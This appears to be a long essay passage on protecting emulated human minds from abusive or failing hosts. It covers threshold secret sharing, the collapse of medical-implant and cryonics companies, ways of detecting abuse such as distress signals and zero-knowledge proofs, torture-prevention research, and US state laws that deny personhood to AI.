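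Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three hosts can find the secret. Hosts 1, 2 and 3 calculate 3 × 64 − 3 × 96 + 37, which is −59, and add 101 to get the secret, 42. If only hosts 1 and 2 pool their shares, they know just that the curve passes through 64 and 96. Exactly one such curve exists for each possible secret from 0 to 100, and they can't tell which is right. Unlike homomorphic encryption, this method guarantees that a faster computer wouldn't help them, because their shares don't contain the missing information.

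A mind's state is a long list of numbers, and the same method can split each number among five hosts. Three corrupt hosts could then read the whole state together, but two would learn nothing. If fires destroyed two hosts, the other three could restore the state. In general, any *t* of the *n* hosts can read the mind, and losing *n* − *t* + 1 of them stops it.

Suppose that in a given year each host has a 10% chance of being coerced, independently of the others. The chance that exactly three of the five are coerced is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%. Adding the chances of four and five brings the total to about 0.9%. The table gives the results for other thresholds, assuming that each host also has a 10% chance of failing.

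| Threshold | Coerced hosts needed to read the mind | Chance of that | Failed hosts needed to stop it | Chance of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 41% | 5 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2 | 8.1% | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 3 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.05% | 2 | 8.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.001% | 1 | 41% |

A mind should choose a high threshold if it fears torture more than death, and a low one if its hosts are honest but their hardware is unreliable. An annual risk of 0.9% is high for someone who hopes to live for centuries, since it adds up to about 35% over fifty years. With eleven hosts and a threshold of six, the fifty-year risk falls to about 1.5%.

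These sums assume that an attacker can't use shares collected in earlier years. Otherwise, an attacker could collect one share per decade until they had enough. To prevent this, the hosts can replace their shares regularly. They use new random numbers to split zero among themselves, and each host adds its piece to its old share. The secret is still 42, but old shares can't be combined with new ones to recover it. Each host must then delete its old share, but as with the original scan, nobody can prove that it has.

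### Hosts that fail together

The multiplication above is valid only if trouble at one host doesn't make trouble at another more likely. Five hosts under one government answer to the same courts and police, so one order could apply to all of them. If the chance of such an order is 10%, the chance of losing control is at least 10%, no matter how many hosts there are.

Five companies with separate names may also rent their machines from the same cloud supplier. An administrator there might be able to reach three of the machines, and a power cut or billing dispute could stop all five. Hosts in different countries that run the same software share its flaws. If a single event has a 2% chance each year of hitting all five hosts, on top of their separate risks, the total risk rises from 0.9% to 2.8%. Adding more hosts exposed to the same event cannot bring it below 2%. The mind would gain more by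 moving one or two hosts to another country, another supplier and another line of business than by adding six of the same kind.

### Calculating on shares

Secret sharing by itself protects a mind only while it is stored. If the hosts combined their shares to run it, the machine that received them would hold a readable copy of the mind. Secure multi-party computation, or joint computation, lets the hosts compute on their shares without combining them.

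To add two secrets, each host adds its own shares of them, and the results are shares of the sum. Multiplication takes more work because multiplying two of these curves gives one with a term in *x*⁴, which takes five points to determine. The hosts therefore have to exchange messages after each multiplication to get back to a curve that three points determine. In the simplest version all five hosts must take part, so one crashed host stalls the running mind even though its stored state is safe. To avoid this, the hosts can prepare shared random numbers in advance that let any three of them finish a multiplication, or the survivors can split the state again among a new group.

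Joint computation is expensive, partly because each host does at least as much arithmetic as a single unprotected machine would. Five hosts therefore need at least five times the hardware, which is more than even Hanson's best-paid workers could afford.

The hosts also need enormous bandwidth. If a model performed 10^18 operations a second and each one made a host send a 32-bit number, that host would need 40 million links of 800 gigabits a second, a speed found in the newest data centres. A brain model can need far less bandwidth, because the hosts can add up all the inputs to a neuron before they exchange a message. Updating 86 billion neurons a thousand times a second would then take about 3,400 such links for each host, plus more to check which neurons had reached their firing threshold. But a reduction this large requires revealing to the hosts which neurons connect to which, and that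 wiring is a large part of what makes the mind a particular person.

Delays caused by distance are harder to avoid. A signal takes about 30 milliseconds to travel 6,000 kilometres through optical fibre. If each simulated millisecond needed ten rounds of messages, hosts that far apart would take 300 milliseconds to calculate it, and simulating a day of the mind's life would take 300 days. Hosts in the same building could exchange messages in microseconds, but then a single fire or search warrant could affect all of them.

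Existing systems handle far smaller jobs. In *PUMA* (2023), Dong, Lu and colleagues split a language model with seven billion parameters among three machines, which took about five minutes to produce each word or part of a word. An ordinary machine running the same model produces many per second. Researchers have since built faster systems, but running a whole human brain this way is not feasible.

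The hosts could split control of the key instead. One host would do the heavy calculation on homomorphically encrypted data. Five others would share the key and jointly do the work of Christiano's controller, checking each result and decrypting only what the mind chose to say. They could also remember the last step they had approved and refuse to approve it twice, which would make the counting chip unnecessary. In discussing that chip, Christiano observes that the real critical ingredient is "me trusting someone on the outside". Here the mind would trust that no three of the five would conspire. If three did, they could decrypt everything, which no group could do with a properly obfuscated controller. If the host doing the calculation quit, the others would need a recent copy of the encrypted state and somewhere to run it.

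### People who depended on a company's machines

No emulated mind has ever had a host, but people have relied on companies to maintain their eye and brain implants or keep their relatives frozen, and some of those companies failed. Second Sight Medical Products made the Argus II, a retinal implant that about 350 people received. A camera in a pair of sunglasses sent its picture to a small processor, which reduced it to 60 points for the implant. This gave some blind people enough vision to see the stripes of a crosswalk. *Brain-computer interface commercialization* (Powell and Zhou, 2026) reports that the implants brought in about $32 million in revenue, against nearly $300 million of investment and grants over two decades.

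In July 2019 the company told users that it was discontinuing the device but that support would not change. By March 2020 it had run out of money. It laid off most of its staff and sold its laboratory equipment, laptops and even shelves, according to Science Friday's *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (2022). It didn't tell the users, and some found out when they had a medical problem and nobody at the company answered the phone.

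Most of the implants didn't fail that day. Terry Byland, who has one in each eye, could still use his, but nobody could repair them. When another user, Ross Doerr, needed to be checked for a brain tumour, he couldn't find out whether an MRI scan was safe for him. Doerr said he had learned that lifetime support means "the life of the company making the promise". Second Sight still had some spare glasses and processors, but as far as the reporters know, most users learned of them only after the investigation began.

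Rita Leggett lost a medical implant that still worked. Surgeons in Melbourne gave her the device, from the Seattle company NeuroVista, in November 2010 as one of fifteen people in a trial. It warned her of epileptic seizures about fifteen minutes ahead, in time to take medication. She had averaged three seizures a month before the implant. During the two-year trial she had none, according to Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life*. NeuroVista spent $70 million and ran out of funding in 2013.

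Leggett tried to buy the implant, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage. But its battery lasted only three years, and there would be no company to help if a lead broke or the wound became infected. Surgeons took it out, and her seizures came back. The New Yorker article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* reports that she wept when asked about it six years later. Another patient in the trial, Hannah Galvin, hated hers and was relieved to lose it.

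Leggett was a willing customer and could raise money, but one customer couldn't keep a company's engineers employed. Even a rich emulated mind would be in the same position if only one company understood its software.

Cryonics companies, which freeze the dead in the hope of later revival, face the same problem over a longer period. By May 1970 Robert Nelson had bought an underground vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth, near Los Angeles, where he planned to keep nine bodies, according to All That's Interesting. His company went broke after five years. Liquid nitrogen deliveries stopped, and about eight bodies thawed and decomposed, as Time's *The Rip Van Winkle Wrinkle* reported. Nelson claimed he had kept refilling one capsule for about a year before the relatives stopped paying.

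The relatives of three of the dead, who had paid $31,294 between them, sued Nelson and a mortician who had worked with him. The newsletter Cryonics reported in July 1981 that the court had awarded about $928,000. The award was roughly thirty times what they had paid, but the bodies could no longer be saved. Perry (1992), in a history of the early cryonics organisations, attributes much of the horror to the fact that patients can thaw.

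A digital state withstands lapses in upkeep better than a frozen body does, because disks keep their contents when the power goes off. If a host goes bankrupt, the mind can survive in storage for years, as long as someone takes the disks before a liquidator wipes and sells them.

A solvent company can fail its patients too. In September 2021 two former spouses each claimed to be in charge of KrioRus, a Russian cryonics company. According to press reports, one side loaded tanks of frozen patients onto trucks, which police intercepted. A patient's contract with KrioRus was little help while people were fighting over who controlled the company. If five hosts each held a share of an emulated mind, a fight over control of one host would put only one share at risk.

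### Money, contracts and successors

A contract with the host protects the mind least when the host goes bankrupt, which is when the mind most needs protection. Sandberg, writing about the implant maker Second Sight on Oxford's practical ethics blog, points out that saying a company has a moral duty to support its implants achieves nothing if the company is bankrupt and can't. He thinks duties of after-care might work when a company merges or changes its business, but that they would also slow the implant market by adding liabilities.

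Researchers often don't provide for after-care even when they can foresee the end of a trial. *The ethics of explantation* quotes a finding that most sponsors of brain-implant trials pay neither for removal nor for a rechargeable battery. The paper also cites a proposal by the ethicist Joseph Fins that whoever implants a device in a trial should have to provide and pay for the patient's continuing care. Ethics boards in the United States have approved trials with no plan for what happens afterwards, and *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* lists this among the reasons patients lose devices that help them. Insurers can then refuse to pay because the device is still experimental. At least one developer interviewed for *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants* had written continued access into its trial protocols. Another called the matter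 a grey area, because participants agree to take part after hearing many times that they may not benefit.

Money set aside in advance protects a mind better than a promise, if there is enough of it. Suppose a mind costs $50,000 a year to run, payable at the start of each year, and its fund earns 2% above inflation. It needs $2.55 million to run indefinitely. If computing gets 10% cheaper every year, $425,000 is enough, but if computing prices don't fall, that smaller fund runs out in just over nine years. The mind could avoid this by slowing down. If cost is proportional to speed, as Hanson expects, $425,000 would keep it running indefinitely at a sixth of human speed, although its friends would age six years for each year it experienced.

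Who holds an emulated mind's money matters as much as the amount. Sandberg notes that participants in an early artificial-vision project, which ran from 1975 to 2005, paid up to $200,000 each and still lost any sight they had gained when the device failed or the study ended. If the host holds the mind's fund, the host's creditors may take it with the host's other assets. A separate trustee who paid the host a month at a time could stop paying a bad host and use the rest to hire another.

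Finding a successor was difficult for Second Sight's users. A planned merger with a French implant maker, Pixium Vision, fell through in 2021, and by November 2023 Pixium was in receivership, according to Neurotech Reports' *Retinal Implant Startups Turn to Optical Technology*. In 2022 Second Sight instead merged with Nano Precision Medical, which made drug implants. The merger plan included limited continued support for Argus II users, according to Foundation Fighting Blindness' *Second Sight Agrees to Merger to Maintain Retinal and Cortical Prostheses Programs* (2022). The merged company put the vision business into a subsidiary, Cortigent, to develop a newer brain implant called Orion.

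In August 2026 the parent announced that Cortigent would merge with ClearOne, a conferencing company that had sold its products and ended 2025 with $220,000 in unrestricted cash. Koff (2026), in *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home*, reports substantial doubt that either company can stay in business. The merger is meant to raise $10 million to $15 million, and Koff thinks bringing Orion to market could cost ten times as much. Each successor had a reason to want the technology, but the old users brought in little or no money. Pixium's collapse is also a reason not to name a competitor as the backup host, because whatever ruins one company in a small market may ruin the other.

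Sandberg suggests contracts that release a device's technical information if its maker goes bankrupt, along with open standards that would let other people maintain it. He admits that maintenance may still cost more than patients can afford. For an emulated mind, such a contract would have to cover the simulation software and a documented format for the mind's state, so that another host could run it. It would also have to fund a notice period long enough to transfer the mind. Copying a human emulation at ten gigabits a second would take at least nine days, so a week's warning would be too short.

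## How abuse could be detected

A mind can move to a better host only if somebody finds out that its current one is mistreating it. People who investigate cruelty normally have a victim who remembers it, a body that shows injuries, and records that the abuser didn't write. The operator of an emulated mind controls its memory, its body, and the records.

### A witness with nothing to report

An emulated mind that tells an inspector nobody has hurt it may be lying out of fear, as a human prisoner might. It may also be sincere, because the operator restored a snapshot from before the abuse or, as with edited consent, changed what the mind believes. Chomanski quotes the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who compare the manager of a simulated world to a god who can change that world's past by going back to a save point.

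Rewinding a mind can leave one clue, which is missing time. If the operator torments the mind from two o'clock until three and then restores the two o'clock snapshot, the mind has lost an hour, and a friend who called at half past two got no answer. The operator can avoid this by secretly copying the mind and tormenting the copy instead. The original keeps its appointments and truthfully tells the inspector that it is happy, and no examination of its memory would reveal what is happening to the copy.

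Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance of abuse. If half of all abused human prisoners would report it in a private interview, and nobody makes false complaints, one prisoner's denial lowers the probability to about 5%. A mind with a secret copy would give the same answer whether or not the operator was abusing the copy, so its denial leaves the probability at 10%, however many times the inspector interviews it.

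An emulated mind's testimony would be worth much more if the mind had a single timeline. If nobody could edit the mind either, it should remember any abuse it has suffered, and its testimony would be about as reliable as a human prisoner's. But it still couldn't testify about the treatment of copies made from the original scan or from snapshots taken before the protection began.

### Access, Monitor, Prevent

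Saad and Bradley (2022), in *Digital suffering*, propose to judge whether a digital mind is suffering by examining its internal states, so that nobody has to rely on what it says. They are the philosophers who later invented Emma. Their strategy has three steps:

1. **Access.** Developers may create an advanced digital system only if it is "functionally connected" to a normal human. This means that one could in principle turn the human into the system gradually, without ever changing how the parts work together, down to the level of detail that determines behaviour.
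2. **Monitor.** Somebody watches the system for the states that accompany suffering in humans. These include complaints and other behaviour, along with whatever patterns of brain activity neuroscientists can link to suffering.
3. **Prevent.** The people in charge keep the system out of those states, either by shielding it from harmful stimuli or by changing how it processes them.

The first step depends on the "dancing qualia" argument, which Saad and Bradley take from the philosopher David Chalmers. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks to you.) Imagine looking at a red apple while scientists replace your neurons, one by one, with chips that do exactly the same job. If you ended up seeing the apple as green, your experience must have changed at some stage, and the scientists could switch you back and forth between the stages before and after the change. You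 would see the apple flicker between red and green. But because the chips do the same job as the neurons, you would keep saying that you saw an ordinary red apple. It is hard to believe that a clear-headed person could miss the flickering, so Saad and Bradley conclude that your experience at the end can't be very different from your experience at the start.

To keep the change from being spread so thinly that no single step is noticeable, Saad and Bradley allow the scientists to switch up to a tenth of the brain at once, so about ten steps cover the whole distance. If the series led from comfort to agony, at least one step would have to contain a tenth of the difference. That is roughly one point on a doctor's ten-point pain scale, which most people would notice if it kept coming and going. Saad and Bradley accept that smaller differences could escape the argument. They also conclude only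 that *if* the digital system is conscious, its experiences resemble the human's.

Brain emulation suits this test well, because an emulation copies the brain's organisation. Saad and Bradley think that systems built from hand-written rules or by machine learning would almost certainly fail it. But the test also excludes some emulations, because the human at the other end of the series has to be a rational adult without cognitive impairments, psychiatric disorders or drugs in their system. An emulation of someone with dementia would not pass. Saad and Bradley discuss widening the test to include some of these people, but they leave animals, which researchers would probably emulate first, for future research. Developers also can't run the test by building the intermediate stages, since that would mean creating minds that the strategy doesn't yet permit. They would have to show by theory alone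 that a gradual path exists.

The strategy also assumes that human suffering always has some detectable sign in brain activity. The dancing qualia argument conflicts with some theories of consciousness, such as integrated information theory, unless their supporters add further assumptions.

Even if all this is right, the strategy depends on a cooperative operator. Saad and Bradley mainly worry about developers who cause suffering because they can't tell what their systems feel. An operator who wants to cause suffering could use the same instruments to check that he was succeeding. He could also attach the monitor to the mind that others know about and torment a copy elsewhere. Monitoring and prevention also require somebody to read the mind and perhaps edit it, and Christiano's secure home is designed to stop both. Saad and Bradley consider changing a mind's attitudes until its pain no longer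 amounts to suffering, though they acknowledge that this looks like brainwashing.

For an inspector with proper access, examining an emulated mind's activity could be much better than interviewing it. A mind that an operator had edited to say it was content might still show the activity that accompanies pain. The inspector would have to monitor the mind continuously, because an operator could abuse it and then restore a snapshot saved beforehand, which would contain no trace of the abuse.

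### Signs outside the machine

An inspector who can't trust anything inside the machine can still measure how much electricity it uses. Suppose a data centre draws one gigawatt and contains 500,000 AI chips, and each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and has 200 gigabytes of memory. Those chip figures are roughly right for recent hardware. The field report's estimate of 10^19 operations a second for a human emulation would then require 10,000 chips, and its estimate of 1 to 3 petabytes of memory would require 5,000 to 15,000. One mind running at human speed would therefore use about 2% of the data centre's chips and draw about 20 megawatts.

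The estimate that one mind would need 2% of the data centre assumes that the chips run at their full rated speed. If they ran at only a tenth of that speed because they spent most of their time waiting for data, one mind would need 20% and would be hard to hide. If chips became a hundred times better, it would need 0.02%. A large data centre's power use can easily vary by more than 2% with the weather and its customers' work, so metering power would probably not reveal a single victim.

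Larger crimes would be easier to spot. On the same assumptions, running 5,000 copies at once would take a hundred such data centres, and running one mind at 1,000 times human speed would take twenty. In the early years of emulation, power meters could reveal a mass interrogation or a mind being made to live through about five years in a weekend, but they would become less useful as hardware improved. They also can't distinguish the torment of an emulated mind from other computing, such as weather forecasting.

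An inventory of chips would show who could run a human emulation. As long as that takes 10,000 chips, there would be few suspects. But an inventory doesn't show what the chips are doing. An operator could declare that a legitimate job needs 100 hours of computing when it needs 98, and use the other two for a secret copy. The inventory would also miss stolen processor time and chips sold before it began. If a mind could one day run on a home computer, the inventory would have to cover everybody's computers, and whoever managed it would have great power over people who had done nothing wrong.

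Signed execution logs give more detail. A chip could sign a record of every program it ran and include in each entry a hash of the one before, so that removing an entry from the middle would break the chain. If the log also identified the snapshot at the start of each run, an inspector could see whether an operator had started the same one twice. But to rule out a secret copy, the inspector would need logs that accounted for every second on every chip that could have run it. An operator who had extracted a chip's signing key, as researchers already have, could also forge its logs. Even with a genuine log, the inspector couldn't tell from the program how the mind was being treated, because the same virtual house could be used for a party or a beating. To show that, the log would have to include everything the mind saw and heard, which would destroy the mind's privacy.

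Whistleblowers can report things that no meter measures. If 20 employees know about a crime and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. A thief working alone has no colleagues to report him, and a highly automated company has few. Staff may also see nothing wrong. Emma's keepers followed their safety rules, and perhaps none of them thought there was anything to report.

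### Encryption shuts out inspectors too

Encryption that stops a torturer from reading a mind also stops an inspector from checking on it. In Christiano's proposal, the encrypted home belongs to its occupant. But a kidnapper could put a stolen mind in an encrypted world of his own design and keep the key, and the police could not tell that world from the kind of home Christiano proposes.

A ban on encrypted minds would leave law-abiding minds exposed to their operators. If an agency held a master key instead, anyone who stole or commandeered it could read every mind in the country. Splitting the key among several trustees would reduce this risk, but once enough of them agreed to look inside a mind, they would see everything in it. Compromises that reveal much less are more promising.

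One way to detect abuse is to let the mind call for help. The operator carries its messages, so he could drop a distress call. To prevent this, the home could send a chosen outsider a short encrypted message every hour, of the same length whether it meant "all is well" or "help". The operator couldn't tell which it was, and if he blocked every message, the silence would alert the outsider. The outsider would start each exchange by sending a new random number for the home to include in its reply, so that the operator couldn't replay an old message.

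If the outsider reacted to every missed message, ordinary network failures would cause many false alarms. Waiting three days would avoid most of them, but a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would live through more than eight years in that time. The scheme also requires that the operator can't run a second copy of the mind, since he could torment the copy while the known mind reported that all was well. Nor can he be able to read the mind's state, because if he saw it choose "help", he could rewind it until it chose the other message. A mind with all these protections is already hard to torture, so the signal would be most useful if the operator was starving it of computing power, cutting it off from its friends or threatening to delete it.

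Another compromise uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let you convince someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 right answers he is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

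Cryptographers know how to prove that a calculation followed set rules without revealing its data. The program that runs an encrypted mind could prove that each state followed from the last according to approved rules, and that no marker on an agreed list of signs of suffering had passed its limit. Saad and Bradley's method would supply the list. An inspector would learn that the operator had kept the rules, but nothing about the mind's thoughts.

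This is difficult because somebody must write the rules as exact arithmetic. A proof can show that activity in a certain group of neurons stayed below 0.8, but not that nobody humiliated the emulated mind. A patient abuser would look for cruelties that stayed within every limit. The proofs would also add to the cost of running the mind.

An inspection program inside the encrypted environment could make much subtler judgements than a list of limits allows, while reporting only "yes" or "no" once a day. A year of answers would reveal at most 365 bits about a mind whose state fills petabytes. But even a few bits can be dangerous if someone else chooses the questions, because twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one name out of a million. The mind should therefore insist on a published program that nobody can change without its permission.

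The distress signal is the simplest of these, and it lets the mind decide what counts as abuse. But if an operator changed the mind's judgement before sealing it in its home, it might never call for help. Proofs and inspection programs depend instead on someone else's definition of suffering. None of these methods would find a copy on a machine that nobody knew about.

### What has worked in human prisons

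The best evidence about preventing this kind of abuse comes from human detention, where guards also control their victims' surroundings. Carver and Handley write in the introduction to their 2016 book, *Does Torture Prevention Work?*, that treaties had required states to take preventive measures for decades, but no one had systematically tested them. They tested four groups of measures: safeguards during arrest, detention and interrogation; prosecution of torturers; complaints bodies; and monitoring of places of detention.

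The research covered 16 countries, including Norway, Turkey, India and Ethiopia, from 1985 to 2014. *Factor interaction in prevention of torture* (Petersen, 2018) explains that the researchers scored each measure from 0 to 2, with separate scores for a country's laws and its practice. They scored torture from 0 to 3 for how common it was, then added a point if it happened throughout the country and another if it was especially severe. They looked for correlations between the scores for the measures and the scores for torture, and checked which remained after controlling for democracy, conflict, economic development and population.

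Officials' practices mattered much more than the law. Detention practice had by far the strongest link with lower torture, followed by prosecution and monitoring practices. Only detention practice still had a fairly consistent link after adjusting for the other factors. Complaints bodies had "no detectable preventive effect", according to International Law Observer, although they may still provide a remedy for individuals.

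Petersen, a former vice-chair of the United Nations subcommittee that inspects prisons, warns that these correlations don't prove cause. A government that closes its secret prisons may already have decided to stop torturing people. He also suspects that some of the apparent progress, in Turkey for example, was a shift to methods that leave no marks, such as suffocation or sleep deprivation. This would be a much bigger problem with emulated minds, because an operator could remove the marks of any method by restoring a snapshot.

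The United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (2002, in force since 2006) set up the main international system of prison visits. It gives a UN subcommittee and independent national bodies access to places of detention and to all information about how many people are held there and how they are treated. Inspectors choose which places to visit and whom to interview, and they can hold the interviews without witnesses. A state can object to a visit by the subcommittee only temporarily and for urgent reasons, such as a natural disaster. Officials may not punish anyone for giving inspectors information, even if it is false.

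Carver and Handley's results provide little evidence about this particular system. APT, the Association for the Prevention of Torture, notes that only two of the countries had a working national body under the protocol, and only for part of the period. APT still takes the findings to show that monitoring in general has a clear effect, but the full analysis doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Petersen thinks averaging across countries hid the best example. In parts of Georgia, monitors visited police stations every week, and police torture fell dramatically. Campaigners there were also promoting an anti-torture law and educating officials and the public, so the visits may explain only part of the fall.

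The table shows how the main safeguards would fare if the prisoner were an emulated mind.

| Safeguard | How it helps a human prisoner | If someone can copy the prisoner |
|---|---|---|
| No unofficial places of detention | Inspectors and lawyers know where to look | An operator can open a secret prison by starting a program |
| Telling the family | Relatives can search and complain if the police hold someone | Nobody searches for a copy, because the person they know is still there |
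| Early access to a lawyer and a judge | Shortens the time alone with interrogators | At 1,000 times human speed, one day's delay lasts 2.7 years |
| Recording interrogations | Shows how the police obtained a statement | The operator can hand over one recording out of thousands |
| Medical examination | Can find injuries | A restored snapshot has none |
| Private interviews with inspectors | The prisoner can speak without a guard listening | The conversation runs on the operator's machine, so privacy requires encryption |
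| Less reliance on confessions | The police gain less from torture | Still works, even for copies that nobody has found |

Of all the measures in the study, the absence of unofficial detention had the strongest link with less torture. The equivalent for emulated minds would be a register of every authorised copy and a law making it a crime to run any other copy, however well the operator treats it. Prosecutors would still have to find an unregistered copy, but they would then need to prove only that it existed, not that it had suffered.

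Abuse can be made less rewarding without finding the victim. In Kyrgyzstan, Carver and Handley found that torture increased towards the end of each month, when police struggled to meet their quotas of solved crimes. Courts could refuse to accept a confession, contract or will from an emulated mind unless a counting chip or a group of independent keyholders could confirm how many times someone had asked for it. A judge could then reject a confession that an interrogator got on the 5,000th attempt. This wouldn't deter sadists or spies who wanted a password.

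If regulators ranked operators by the number of reported abuses, those who let inspectors in would look worse than those who let nobody in. Countries can be misjudged in the same way, because investigators hear about more of the torture that happens in open countries than in closed ones. By one measure that Carver and Handley examined and rejected, torture was much more common in the United Kingdom than in Ethiopia. Regulators would do better to treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a violation in itself.

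## What rights the law gives, and who could enforce them

Proof of abuse is useful only if someone can take it to a court with the power to act. No court has dealt with an emulated person, and under existing law she probably could not sue. Some of the things an operator might do to her would allow other people, possibly including the operator, to sue, but mostly for their own losses.

Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* repeats a list of proposed rights for emulated minds that its author presented in 2010. It includes rights not to be shut down, experimented on, edited or copied against their will. The author later wanted to add Sandberg's proposed right to run at a speed that allows normal contact with the outside world. Together these rights would forbid most of what an operator could do, but they don't specify who would go to court if an operator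 ignored them.

### Four ways to classify a mind

If scanning destroys a person's brain, she is legally dead. Most American states define death as the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or all brain function, and someone whose brain has been sliced up for scanning meets that test. Her marriage ends and her heirs inherit her house. A judge would then have to fit the remaining very large file, and the program that runs it, into an existing legal category.

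Property law is the easiest kind of law to apply to an emulated mind. If a thief wiped the emulation's file, the owner could sue for the file's value. But the owner would often be the operator, and the law generally lets people do what they like with their own software. Property law also does little to prevent copying. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student obtained an exam paper before the exam, intending to return it. An English court held that he had not stolen the information in it, because information isn't the kind of property a person can steal. Someone who copies a snapshot of an emulation also leaves the owner's file in place, although he may break laws on hacking or trade secrets.

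Data protection law looks more promising, because it gives rights to the person the data describe. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can see the data a company holds about them, correct mistakes and demand deletion. But the regulation doesn't cover the dead, and a judge would probably conclude that the scan describes a dead woman. Her living friends might have better claims than she does, since her memories of them are arguably their personal data, and they could in principle ask the operator to delete those memories.

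An emulated woman's estate could enforce some promises made to her. If she signed a contract with a host while she was alive, her executor might be able to sue the host for breaking it. But an executor works for the heirs and creditors, and if the estate owned her file and couldn't pay its debts, the executor might have to sell it. A trust would suit her better. Most American states allow people to leave money in trust for a pet, and a court can appoint someone to make the trustee spend it properly. But the model law that many states follow limits other trusts without a human beneficiary to 21 years, and she may hope to live for centuries.

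The emulated mind could claim compensation for what the operator did to her only if she were a legal person. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes two theories of legal personhood. On the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties, so corporations and ships qualify. On the "bundle" theory, personhood is a cluster of separate capacities, such as having fundamental rights or being liable for harm. Emulated minds could qualify under either theory. Under the second, a legislature could start cautiously by letting them sue over torture without letting them vote. That would address one worry Liebman mentions, that whoever controlled a billion artificial minds could swing an election.

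Emulated animals are in a worse legal position than emulated humans. Chomanski points out that the main American law on laboratory animals excludes farm animals and the rats and mice that laboratories use most, so it would not protect an emulated mouse even if a court treated it exactly like a real one.

### Laws that deny personhood to machines

Some American states have closed the fourth category in advance, starting with Idaho in 2022. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* bars anyone from granting personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects or "environmental elements". The rule is in the part of the code on who can be a party to a civil case. Its first draft said "animals", without "nonhuman", and had no exception for companies. According to Liebman, the sponsor seems to have realised within days that this wording covered humans, as animals, and arguably corporations,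 as inanimate objects, and she introduced a corrected version.

The corrected version of Idaho's law doesn't define artificial intelligence. A lawyer for an emulated woman could argue that her intelligence is natural because it developed in a human skull, and that only the machinery is artificial. But most people would call a thinking computer program AI, and a judge who disagreed might still decide that the computer was an inanimate object. The lawyer could also argue that Idaho forbids only *granting* personhood, and that his client wants to keep what she has had since birth. For that argument to work, the judge would have to accept that she was still the same person, even though a death certificate had been issued for her.

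Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) blocks the second argument, because it forbids courts and other public bodies to grant or "recognize" personhood in anything on a list of eleven entries. The list includes artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, and any member of a "taxonomic domain" other than a human being, which the law defines as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. Taxonomic domains are the broadest groups into which biologists sort living things, and an emulated mind belongs to none of them. She would therefore escape the list if she could show that she was neither artificial intelligence nor an inanimate object, terms Utah doesn't define. But the bill's sponsor told senators that it "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it". A judge who gave weight to that purpose would probably rule against her.

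Species matters more than mental ability in Utah's other laws too. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, compares the state's ban on AI personhood with its homicide law, which covers an unborn child at any stage of development. So an embryo that has not yet developed a brain has a protection that a complete human mind without a body would lack.

Tennessee's law, enacted in April 2026, excludes emulated minds most clearly. According to a summary on the bill tracker FastDemocracy, the word "person" in the state's code no longer includes artificial intelligence, an algorithm, a software program, computer hardware or any type of machine. An emulated human is a software program, whether or not she is artificial intelligence. Since Tennessee defines homicide as the killing of another person, deleting her would not be homicide there. The law also excludes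 AI from other terms, including "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to the law firm Orrick. Because the definition governs only how to read statutes, a judge could in theory still find some protection for her in the common law, the rules courts have developed themselves. North Dakota's law has the same limit. Liebman explains that lawmakers removed the ban from that law before passing it and left a general definition of "person", although *The Regulatory Review*'s *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) groups it with the outright bans.

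The most sweeping text is a bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which would declare all AI systems nonsentient "for all purposes" under Ohio law. It defines AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" and producing outputs by computation, which comes close to describing brain emulation. These systems could not marry, own property or manage a company. Any assets associated with one, including an emulated person's savings to pay for computing, would belong to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.

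The bill has stalled. It had committee hearings in October and November 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*. A year later, its sponsor, Thad Claggett, who also chairs the committee, said that none of the committee's eight AI bills was ready for a vote, News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* reports. Lawmakers have until mid-December to act.

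| State | Position in late 2026 | Key words | Would it cover an emulated human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since July 2022 | "artificial intelligence", "inanimate objects" | Probably |
| Utah | In force since May 2024 | The same two categories, and courts may not "recognize" personhood either | Probably |
| Tennessee | Enacted in April 2026 | "a software program" | Almost certainly |
| Ohio | Bill apparently still in committee | "simulating humanlike cognitive functions" | Almost certainly, if it passes |

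Similar bills have had mixed results in other states. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but nearly all the state's attempts to regulate AI had stalled by June, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). A Missouri bill with a definition close to Ohio's also failed this year, according to Ungovr's unofficial tracker, *Missouri* (2026).

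The Regulatory Review objects that none of these laws or bills has an expiry date or provides for a scientific review. It suggests that they lapse after ten years unless renewed, or that legislators be required to reconsider them if a body such as the National Academies reports a material change in the science. The first human emulation would be an obvious occasion to reconsider them. Without such a clause, the emulation would have to persuade a legislature to repeal a law that barred her from owning anything or going to court.

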